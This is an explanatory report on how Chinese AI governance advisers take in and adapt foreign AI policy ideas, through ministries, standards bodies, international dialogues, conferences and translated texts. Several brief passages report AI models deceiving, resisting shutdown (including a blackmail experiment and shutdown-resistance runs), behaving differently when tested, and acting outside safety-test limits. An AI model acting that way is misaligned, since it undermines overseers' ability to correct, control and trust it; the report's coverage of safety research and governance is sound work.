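# How Chinese AI governance experts absorb and adapt foreign policy ideas

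## Who advises China's government on AI, and how does advice become a rule?

China regulates artificial intelligence through narrow rules, one for each kind of product that has worried the authorities, including recommendation feeds, synthetic video, chatbots and AI companions. It has no general AI law. Ministries issue the rules, but much of the content originates with law professors, analysts at state think tanks, members of standards committees, and engineers at companies and laboratories. These advisers follow foreign AI policy closely and use parts of it, usually altered, in what they write for their own government. Academics call this policy transfer, the use in one country of policy ideas or institutions developed in another, whether the borrower copies, adapts or renames them.

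A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) points out that Xi Jinping's use of the word includes national security as well as the proper working of the technology. The "algorithm security self-assessment" that Chinese companies file with the regulator could equally be translated as an "algorithm safety self-assessment".

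### Who decides

The Communist Party leadership sets the direction. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that China must ensure AI is "safe, reliable and controllable", which gave policymakers a goal and left the details to them. Matt Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, doubts the common assumption among foreign observers that Xi settles the details too. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields but had not done so for the AI rules, and Sheehan could often trace individual provisions to think tanks or academics.

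The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes strategies such as the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 but specified no concrete measures. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe such documents as "wish lists". The State Council can also issue administrative regulations on its own authority, but only the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), or its Standing Committee can pass a law.

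Most drafting happens lower down, in the ministries, where the lead agency has changed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Ministry of Science and Technology ran implementation after the 2017 plan and set up advisory committees, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, played only a marginal part. Then the Party began to worry about what algorithms were showing people, which fell within the CAC's remit. The CAC has since led the drafting of most AI-specific rules. It runs the registry where companies file their algorithms, and in April 2026 it opened a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those with missing filings or labels.

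The science ministry became the office of a new Party commission on science and technology after a 2023 reorganisation. People there now call it "the OSTP of China", after the White House science office, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signs the CAC's AI rules and does a lot of the technical work behind them. The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, leads the campaign to spread AI through the economy.

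According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, the science and industry ministries generally favour looser rules and the CAC tighter ones, and the balance shifts with events. Public anger at some use of AI strengthens the case for control, while fear of falling behind the United States weakens it. An adviser's influence therefore depends a good deal on which ministry they have access to and when.

### Who advises

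None of the advisers can pass a law or issue a ministry's rule. What they have is access, in very different amounts.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) probably has the most influence. It is a think tank under MIIT that employs engineers and policy analysts, and it has also worked closely with the CAC. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it plays a central role in national standard-setting, safety evaluations and companies' safety commitments. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, comes closest to writing rules, since regulators rely on its documents when they judge whether a company has complied. Its members include scholars and people from Tencent, SenseTime and Ant.

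Academics write drafts, comment on other people's drafts and join committees. Scholars have published full drafts of an AI law as suggestions. Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led one of these drafts and served on the UN's advisory body on AI. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, led another draft. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance has produced reports that draw lessons from algorithm governance abroad and make recommendations for China. Scholars from the institute and from CAICT also sit on an expert committee that the science ministry set up in 2019. The committee published eight governance principles that year and a set of ethical norms in 2021, neither of which is binding.

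The Shanghai AI Laboratory provides technical knowledge. It joined the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the national computer emergency centre in launching an AI security committee under the CAC. The committee has since grown to 58 member organisations. A newer body, CnAISDA, presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

Concordia AI stands further out. It is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, it has no rule-making power, and what it mainly offers is information, such as its reports on the state of AI safety in China. (It also publishes the newsletter cited above, so one of the more useful English-language sources on these advisers comes from one of them.)

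Advice reaches officials by several routes. Ministries commission research reports, hold consultations and hearings, and talk privately with scientists and executives. A well-placed expert can send recommendations straight to the ministry drafting a rule through what officials call the pishi (批示) process, named after the written comments that leaders add to documents. Companies lobby directly and through an industry association. Qiao-Franco and van Beek observe that experts and company people meet their foreign counterparts more often than officials do, and that the concerns they share help explain where Chinese and foreign rules converge.

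### The policy funnel

Sheehan describes how a problem becomes a regulation as a "policy funnel" with four layers. The 2023 rules on generative AI are the easiest example to trace through those layers.

The process starts with a change in the real world, in this case the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI released it five days after Chinese regulators had finalised their rules on "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic text, images, audio and video. Those rules technically covered most of what a chatbot does, but their drafters had been thinking about deepfakes.

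The ideology of Xi and the Party comes next. It determines what counts as a problem and which solutions are unacceptable. For chatbots, the problem was largely control of information, so the CAC's draft required them to "embody Core Socialist Values".

Scholars, think-tank analysts, AI scientists, journalists and corporate lobbyists then argue over solutions to the issue in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Nobody there contradicts Xi's stated wishes. Within that limit, Sheehan found the AI debate unusually open, perhaps because the subject was technical and new and the ministries did not yet have interests to defend.

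The last stage is the bureaucracy, where the CAC writes the draft, often with experts from other ministries' institutes. It then brings in those ministries as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in the rule and helps with enforcement.

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. They required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no language model could guarantee, and a lively public debate followed about how to keep content controls without crushing the industry. Seven government bodies issued the final version that summer. Sheehan calls it "significantly less restrictive", and it exempts research that never reaches the public. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the softening came from the critics and how much from the government's own worry about growth.

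Ideas move in both directions between the layers. The rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps. The version released at the end of 2021 also protected workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, because academics and journalists had documented how food delivery riders lived. This is one of the clearest cases of advice from outside the government reaching a binding text, and the advice was domestic.

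Sheehan built the funnel by tracing the parts of finished regulations back to their origins. This method captures the ideas that survived but tends to miss those that were dropped, so it probably overstates the advisers' influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a more sceptical account, in which scholars still argue hard over how to govern AI, but officials have grown warier since the first burst of rule-making and little of the argument appears to reach policy. On this view, the CAC now exerts its influence more through TC260 than through new binding rules. That judgment dates from the framework's 2025 update, and China has since issued binding rules on ethics review and AI companions.

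### What binds and what does not

What comes out of the funnel can carry very different legal weight. From strongest to weakest:

| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binding | No AI law; one AI article in the Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, below a law | None specific to AI |
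| Departmental rule | CAC and other ministries | Binding, below both of the above | Generative AI measures (2023) |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardization Administration | Binding in specified areas | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration | Not enforceable, but regulators refer to it | Standards on training data and security assessment |
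| Framework | TC260 | None | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Expert draft | Scholars | None | Drafts from several universities and academies |

A legal text's rank affects how courts can use it. In *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, an article from the prosecutors' newspaper, the lawyer Zeng Lin explained to 钟 (2026) how this applies to the generative AI measures, which are a departmental rule. Judges can draw on the measures when reasoning about a provider's duty of care or normal industry practice, but cannot use them as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a copyright or whether someone has infringed it.

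But a text's rank is a poor guide to how much it changes what companies do. The AI article that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 is at the top of the table but creates no new duties for developers, and AI Safety in China treats it as mainly a policy signal. Departmental rules rank lower but carry fines.

Non-binding documents can also matter when a binding rule leaves details open. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng gave an example in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*. The binding rules require developers to assess the safety of their generative AI services but don't specify what the assessment should cover. In practice, it largely followed a technical document that TC260 had published in February 2024. The document also advised providers to watch for long-term risks such as deception and self-replication. When the committee began turning it into a national standard, the first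 draft, in May, did not specify those risks. Evidently, advisers can get an idea into a non-binding document and still see it left out of the draft standard that follows.

The State Council planned in both 2023 and 2024 to submit a draft of an overarching AI law to the NPC Standing Committee. In the preface to its 2026 plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but none of the 14 draft laws the plan lists for submission is about AI. In its own plan, quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), the Standing Committee asks the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting, with review to follow as circumstances allow.

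On 3 November 2026, an official of the planning agency again promised to speed up work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later, the Standing Committee ended a session in which it adopted several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities. The AI item it voted on, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), was the ratification of an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

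Observers explain the delay in different ways. Qiao-Franco and van Beek attribute it to more pressing economic problems. Ng mentions a senior NPC official who seemed to prefer flexible use of existing rules and local trials. The French researcher Tom Abram, in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), sees the delay as ordinary Chinese legal practice, which addresses specific problems first and consolidates the rules later, as it has with commercial space activities. These explanations are compatible, and under each of them, targeted rules govern AI instead. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists those in force by late 2026, which cover recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI services, content labels, ethics review and, since July, AI companions.

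Scholars have kept drafting model laws in the meantime. A group at Nanjing University published a third one, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Zhejiang University added another in October 2026, which Caixin covered in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026).

### What an adviser can do with a foreign idea

Chinese advisers can draw on a foreign idea only if it exists when they need it. When China began work on its first algorithm rules, its policy analysts hoped to learn from the debates on the EU's AI Act, the European law that sorts AI systems by risk. Sheehan reports that the EU moved slowly and the analysts had to go ahead without it. When a foreign model is available, an adviser can copy, adapt, rename or reject it.

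Copying means adopting a provision nearly unchanged. The closest example is the treatment of open-source AI in the Academy of Social Sciences draft, whose institutional design came from the AI Act. But Qiao-Franco and van Beek speak only of "inspiration", so the copy may be loose.

Adapting a foreign policy idea means keeping its principle but changing the mechanism for applying it. The same draft adopted the EU's tiered classification and combined it with a negative list, under which only listed activities need a permit.

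Renaming an idea can make it politically easier to handle. "Deepfakes" had become a toxic word in China, so Tencent promoted the blander "deep synthesis", and the new term ended up in the title of a binding regulation.

Rejecting a foreign policy idea can take as close a reading of the foreign text as borrowing from it, though strictly it isn't transfer. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University argue against starting with one comprehensive law, the form the EU chose, in a China Daily interview, *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They say AI carries different risks in different industries, so sector rules fit better and a comprehensive law tends to be too general. They reject this approach only for now, and expect China to move to a national AI law once the conditions are right.

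## Which people and meetings carry foreign ideas into China?

Chinese advisers mostly learn about foreign AI policy from documents, often in translation. A much smaller group also meets the people who write them, at the UN, at government summits, in closed meetings between scientists, and at conferences in China. There, advisers can argue with the people who wrote a proposal and find out which parts they are least sure of.

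### UN bodies

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI. The law professor Zhang Linghan was one of two Chinese experts on it, according to Global Times. The other was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In its final report in September 2024, the body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a policy dialogue between governments, both of which the UN has since created.

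The panel presented its first report to that dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-member panel co-chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. Advisers returning from Geneva could therefore cite the panel's findings, but they had no proposed rules to copy. Ideas also went the other way. In Geneva that same week, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models.

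The Chinese government wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, which makes UN warnings easy to repeat in China. AI Safety in China summarised a 2025 interview with Li Yan, who directs technology research at a leading national security think tank. Li sharply criticised American AI strategy. She also warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, and noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had compared this danger to pandemics. Citing Guterres presumably makes it easier for someone at such a think tank to raise a worry that many Chinese readers associate with Silicon Valley.

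### Government summits

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, attended, as did the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States and the EU. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit mainly gave China the category of frontier AI and an official text that advisers could cite when arguing that frontier AI needed separate attention.

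China gained less from the next two summits. It sent officials to Seoul in May 2024 but did not join the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, it signed the final declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Chinese institutions also introduced CnAISDA to a foreign audience there, but by then the hosts had shifted the emphasis from safety towards investment and adoption.

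Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review, chaired by Bengio, of the scientific evidence. Zeng Yi sat on the panel of government nominees that advised on the interim edition of May 2024. Before the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (for example, recognising that they are being tested).

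### Scientists and former officials

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together without their governments. The scientists first met in Britain in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines". No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. The signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua. In Venice in September 2024, the group asked governments for emergency preparedness agreements, and in Shanghai in July 2025 it asked for red lines that others could verify.

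TC260's technical document mentioned both self-replication and deception a month before the Beijing meeting, so references to them in other Chinese documents may not come from the Beijing statement. The scientists may already have been talking to TC260's drafters, or both groups may have read the same papers.

Many of the same people met again in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists 14 steering committee members. Five came from Chinese institutions: Xue, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse. The committee also included Bengio, Russell and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. All of them took part as individuals, so they could agree to things their institutions might not have.

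Talks between only Americans and Chinese tend to be more guarded. Diplomats call them "track two" when the participants are experts and former officials who cannot commit their governments. The Brookings Institution and a security centre at Tsinghua have run a track-two dialogue on AI since 2019, and spent part of it writing a shared glossary. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had held unpublicised meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

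Little of what people say in such talks becomes public. A partial exception is an autumn 2026 article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article draws on conversations with a core participant in track-two talks, several go-between organisations, a former OpenAI engineer and the California state senator Jerry McNerney. It proposed that the governments use the official talks due in November to agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, settle which incidents to report and how fast, and include AI in their wider exchanges, with more countries heard. Chinese regulators already grade risks by level at home, so China was probably exporting at least one of these ideas rather than importing it.

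The official talks could also become a channel for experts. Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that Xi and Trump launched a regular dialogue at the White House on 24 September. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

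China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan, at a Brookings event in October, proposed technical exchanges on evaluating loss-of-control risk, testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and building sandboxes that actually contain them. These are jobs for evaluators and engineers more than for diplomats. Kyle Chan of Brookings added that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top", which only official talks can give.

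Whether advisers will get seats is less clear. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements still did not identify who would staff the new channel for reporting AI incidents.

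### The World AI Conference

The World AI Conference (WAIC), which takes place in Shanghai every July, is probably the best opportunity for a foreign scientist to reach Chinese officials, companies and academics in one trip. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes it as a hub for workshops, policy dialogues and side events. Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2025, and Xi Jinping gave the keynote in 2026, amid what DigiChina's *Forum* calls escalating tension between the United States and China over AI.

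On 17 July 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran a forum there under the guidance of the science ministry. According to Science and Technology Daily's *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (2026), Bengio warned by video that AI could bring serious danger if people made reckless decisions or used it to serve a few. Sören Mindermann, a Cambridge researcher and one of the two lead writers of the Singapore report, was more specific. He made two proposals for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download:

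- Developers should remove the most dangerous pandemic-related knowledge from the training data, because a model that has learned it is hard to make forget.
- Cloud companies should check users' identities and limit high-risk capabilities to people they can trust.

A named foreigner presented two usable ideas to an audience at a ministry-backed event. The delivery of foreign ideas is rarely better documented than this, but the event doesn't show that anyone in the ministry adopted them.

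Chinese speakers at the same forum explained safety in local terms. Xiong Hui, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus, described three levels of protection: law and punishment deter wrongdoing, constraints built into the algorithms make it impossible, and alignment removes the wish to do it. A Chinese audience would recognise the pattern from the Party's anti-corruption slogan that officials should not dare to be corrupt, should not be able to, and should not want to. Alignment, a technical term from Western AI laboratories, corresponds to the third part of the slogan. Xiong thought most current work was still at the first level.

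According to Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026), Bengio also proposed three principles at the conference: mandatory safety verification, standardised risk management and a fair distribution of the gains.

Visitors to WAIC 2026 disagreed about how far Chinese officials had absorbed foreign ideas about AI safety. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". But Alvin Wang Graylin reports in the same collection that people close to the regulators still took "safety" to mean security and control of information. Both could be right, since a leader can change what he says faster than regulators change their habits.

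### Concordia AI as broker

Concordia AI held its own forum two days after the ministry's. It has built much of its work around being a broker, someone people on both sides will reply to. Its July 2024 forum put Bengio on the same programme as Zhou Bowen, Zhang Ya-Qin, Gao Wen of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory and both Chinese members of the UN advisory body. The 2026 forum brought back Bengio and Zhou and added Xue Lan, the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. Concordia AI lists their subjects as global governance, open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors.

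Concordia uses these gatherings to release its own work. According to the Economic Information Daily's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026), Concordia launched a new version of a platform that monitors more than 80 models from 16 companies for five kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also released a draft report on responding to AI emergencies for comment. State television covered the forum in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), reporting more than 20 experts and five releases.

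The risks that Concordia's platform tests for matter more than its size. In a November 2025 report summarised by AI Safety in China, CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT itself gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely soon. Concordia's platform applies the foreign emphasis to models on the Chinese market, so an adviser who wants to argue for that emphasis can cite test results from Beijing instead of a paper from London.

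Concordia can also comment on draft standards as a member of TC260's working group on AI safety. Abroad, it has joined the Partnership on AI (an American non-profit association) and an affiliate programme of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. In 2025 its Beijing office received a delegation from a roundtable that the UN's disarmament research institute had launched. Acosta recounts in *Governing advanced AI in practice* that Tse and Zhang Ya-Qin sat on a UN summit panel the same year with a European Commission adviser and an Amazon executive.

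Less is publicly known about Concordia's funding. It has described itself as independent of any government or political group and not funded by one, but that description does not identify its funders. Funding is a sensitive subject in China, where police supervise foreign NGOs' work with local partners under a law in force since 2017.

Concordia works with both Chinese and foreign institutions, which gives it access that few organisations of its size have. Foreign visitors need someone who knows whom to invite, and Chinese institutions need someone who can get Bengio to come. But each side may suspect Concordia of working for the other. A Chinese security official could think it spreads foreign worries that would slow China down, and an American one could think it serves to improve Beijing's image. Concordia also has some interest in showing foreigners that China takes safety seriously, because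 that makes dialogue look worthwhile. Its newsletter does report evidence that China takes safety less seriously, including CAICT's low ranking of loss of control.

### From a UN panel to a Chinese text

Zhang Linghan seems the most obvious person to have carried ideas from an international panel into a Chinese legal text. She joined the UN advisory body in October 2023 and helped present the scholars' draft AI law in Beijing in March 2024. Global Times reports that the draft had a section on international cooperation, but the public record does not establish that anything in the draft came from the UN. The advisory body published its final report six months after the draft, so any influence must have come from earlier discussions or the interim report. Influence could equally have run the other way, from the Chinese drafters to the UN body.

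Zeng Yi brings foreign ideas closer to the regulator. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. The report warned of loss of control and called for a testing and early-warning system centred on the UN, along with emergency procedures to stop risky experiments and halt the deployment of models. In March 2026 Zeng chaired a meeting of more than 50 experts on a further report about frontier AI, with Xue Lan among the committee's advisers (World Internet Conference, 2026). In September, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had itself flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

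Every step up to the March meeting is on record, but the link between that meeting and the CAC's warning is inferred from the timing and the CAC's role as organiser. AI Safety in China suggested only that the 2025 report "could shape" the regulator's views, and noted that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

The regulator may have learned about the risk of loss of control from recent incidents rather than from a committee. In the summer of 2026, several AI models acted outside the limits of their safety tests. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that one of them was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The experts may still have helped by supplying a vocabulary and some proposed procedures before the incidents made them urgent.

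### What narrows the channels

Many Americans doubt that talking to China about AI safety is worth much. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Even the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which supported putting AI on the leaders' agenda, called scepticism about official dialogue appropriate. Some supporters value the talks partly as a source of intelligence. Former US officials interviewed for Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) said the talks offered insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade people in Washington, but it also gives Chinese engineers a good reason to share less in the talks.

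Graylin and colleagues found people on the Chinese side who were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. Their main grievance was export controls and the US lists that restrict dealings with named Chinese companies. Several argued that the controls damage safety, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut its testing first. This argument suits companies that want more chips, though it could still be true, and either way a conversation about safety testing easily turns into one about chips.

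Suspicion also affects which ideas Chinese regulators will consider. Graylin expected them to show little interest in proposals about AI escaping human control, and thought joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI had better prospects. The CAC's warning two months later suggests either that he was too pessimistic about the proposals on human control or that the summer's incidents had changed regulators' minds.

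Travel is another obstacle. In May 2020 Donald Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy from entering the United States on student and exchange visas. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. The ban and the advice may help explain why so many of the meetings described here took place in Singapore, Geneva or Shanghai.

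And then there are very few people on the Chinese side. The same names keep coming up:

| Adviser | Institution | Meetings and panels with foreign experts |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | International Dialogues; World Internet Conference committee; Singapore 2026; Concordia forum 2026 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua University | International Dialogues; Concordia forum 2024; UN summit panel 2025; Singapore 2026 |
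| Andrew Yao | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | International Dialogues; Singapore 2026 |
| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Concordia forums 2024 and 2026; Singapore 2026; science ministry forum 2026 |
| Zeng Yi | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | UN advisory body; International AI Safety Report; Concordia forum 2024; World Internet Conference committee |
| Brian Tse | Concordia AI | Bletchley; UN summit panel 2025; Singapore 2026; Concordia forums |

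Xue, Zhang, Yao and Zhou all earned doctorates in the United States and can debate in English without an interpreter. Most of the people who draft Chinese standards and ministry rules lack this background and seldom attend these meetings. Foreign participants therefore hear mainly from the Chinese experts who are easiest for them to understand, and may overestimate how widely those experts' concerns are shared in Beijing. Several of the meetings would also lose much of their Chinese participation if two or three of these experts retired or fell out of official favour.

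## How are foreign texts translated and read?

A foreign policy text may reach a Chinese drafter as a full translation, a law firm's commentary on WeChat, a paragraph in a think-tank report or an article in a law journal. All of these versions leave something out, and some add material that was not in the original.

### What exists in Chinese

The legal scholar Zhu Yue translated the EU's AI Act in early 2024, just after its final wording became public. By May a Chinese standards journal had published Zhang Xinxin and Ji Yu's analysis, *论欧盟《人工智能法案》中的标准化模式及对我国启示* ("Standardisation in the EU's AI Act and its lessons for China") (2024), which relied on Zhu's translation. Of the paper's 20 references, 19 are in Chinese, including two WeChat posts, and the other is a *Nature* paper about neural networks.

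Working this way is quick, but mistakes get passed along. The EU AI Act bans certain "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", meaning manipulation that people don't notice. At some stage, this seems to have been misread as a ban on superhuman AI. Zhang and Ji, citing a law-firm commentary, include technology that has "surpassed human consciousness" among the banned systems. They later describe the Act as classing AI that exceeds human thought as an unacceptable risk, and discuss networks that might learn to deceive their developers.

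Other scholars read the originals. *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生"布鲁塞尔效应"吗？* ("Will the EU's AI governance plan produce a 'Brussels effect'?"), by Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024), cites dozens of EU documents and English-language studies. As evidence that China leads the world in scientific publications and patent applications on AI, it also cites a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where much of the early debate about AI risk took place.

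Foreign governments occasionally do the translating themselves. Britain published a Chinese summary of the interim International AI Safety Report, and CAICT (2024) cites that summary in *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI risk governance report"). CAICT regularly includes comparative chapters in its work. The one in this report is short enough for an official to read in ten minutes and covers how the EU, the United States, Britain, Singapore and China each categorize and control AI risks.

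CAICT's next such chapter, in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("AI safety governance research report"), loses context at that length. CAICT (2026) reports that Britain has "started the legislative process" on AI, because a bill passed its first reading in the House of Lords in March 2025. But it was a private member's bill without government backing, and a first reading is a formality. Elsewhere, the report says that in a well-known experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed its testers to avoid being shut down. The victim in the original experiment was a fictional engineer at an invented company.

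Readers of CAICT's reports learn a good deal about foreign safety research. The 2026 edition covers an experiment in which an OpenAI model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and research on models that behave better when they detect a test. CAICT thanks the China University of Political Science and Law and the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences for their help with that edition. Scholars at both institutions have led drafts of an AI law, so the people who write the reports are in touch with those drafting the law.

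Several of the best-known books on AI risk are also available in Chinese. CITIC Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015 and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, under a title that means roughly "AI reborn", in 2020. Zhejiang Education Publishing House published Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in 2018, and Hunan Science and Technology Press published Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* in 2023. Neither Su and Shen nor Zhang and Ji cite any of these books, which may matter more to scientists and general readers than to lawyers.

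### The article on "foreign experience and the Chinese path"

Many articles in Chinese law journals follow the same structure. They describe a problem in Chinese law, summarise how a foreign jurisdiction handles it, criticise the foreign solution and end with proposals for China. Their titles usually include "lessons" (启示), "mirror" (镜鉴) or "Chinese path" (中国路径).

Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, follow the plan closely in *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"), whose subtitle is "EU experience and the Chinese path". It appeared in a journal of German studies at Tongji University in Shanghai, which had published Su and Shen's article earlier that year. Xu and Zhang find five faults in Chinese law-making and take each through the same steps:

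| Fault in China | What the EU does | Their objection to it | Their proposal for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No settled balance between safety and development | Aims to support innovation while protecting health, safety and rights | In practice safety comes first, and companies may leave | Put development first, within fixed safety limits |
| No agreement on whether to have one law or many | One law for all sectors | It ignores differences between sectors and dates quickly | A general law plus separate rules for particular uses |
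| Several ministries with overlapping powers | EU and national regulators, plus test schemes that involve companies | Companies may capture the regulator | A national AI authority, with sector regulators, companies and industry associations |
| Risk grading that is patchy and vague | Four levels of risk | The levels are static while the technology changes | Grade each use in its setting, and regrade it over time |
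| Rules that stop at the border | Rules for foreign companies that serve the EU market | Protectionist, and likely to cause conflicts of law | Apply Chinese law abroad, and block other countries' attempts to do the same |

Chinese experts mostly change the EU's answers but keep its questions. Someone starting from China's own problems might not have ranked extraterritorial reach among the top five, since the 2023 generative AI measures already cover foreign services offered to the public in China. The gap in China's rules looks larger when they are compared with the EU's AI Act, which has a whole article on whom it applies to.

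Xu and Zhang accuse the EU of "long-arm jurisdiction", a phrase that Chinese officials normally use for American sanctions. Yet they propose that Chinese law should apply to any AI activity abroad that affects, or may affect, China's national interest, the public interest or individuals' lawful rights. That is arguably broader than the EU rule, which depends on a system being sold in the EU or its output being used there. The wording is also closer to China's Data Security Law of 2021 than to anything in the AI Act. Xu and Zhang seem to use the EU's example to justify their proposal while borrowing very little of the Act's text.

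Xu and Zhang want regulators to be able to lower a system's risk grade, since a self-driving car may be high-risk today but much safer once the technology and the roads improve. They also worry that the EU's ban on subliminal manipulation could catch ordinary personalised recommendations. They would allow the feeds on Douyin and Taobao but ban services that sign people up or renew subscriptions without consent. However, the EU ban applies only where a technique distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Xu and Zhang leave out that condition, which makes the ban look much wider than it is. The EU's risk levels are also less static than they suggest, because the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses.

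They recommend learning from the EU's two-level system of regulators, although they admit that the relationship between China's central government and its provinces is fundamentally different from that between the EU and its member states.

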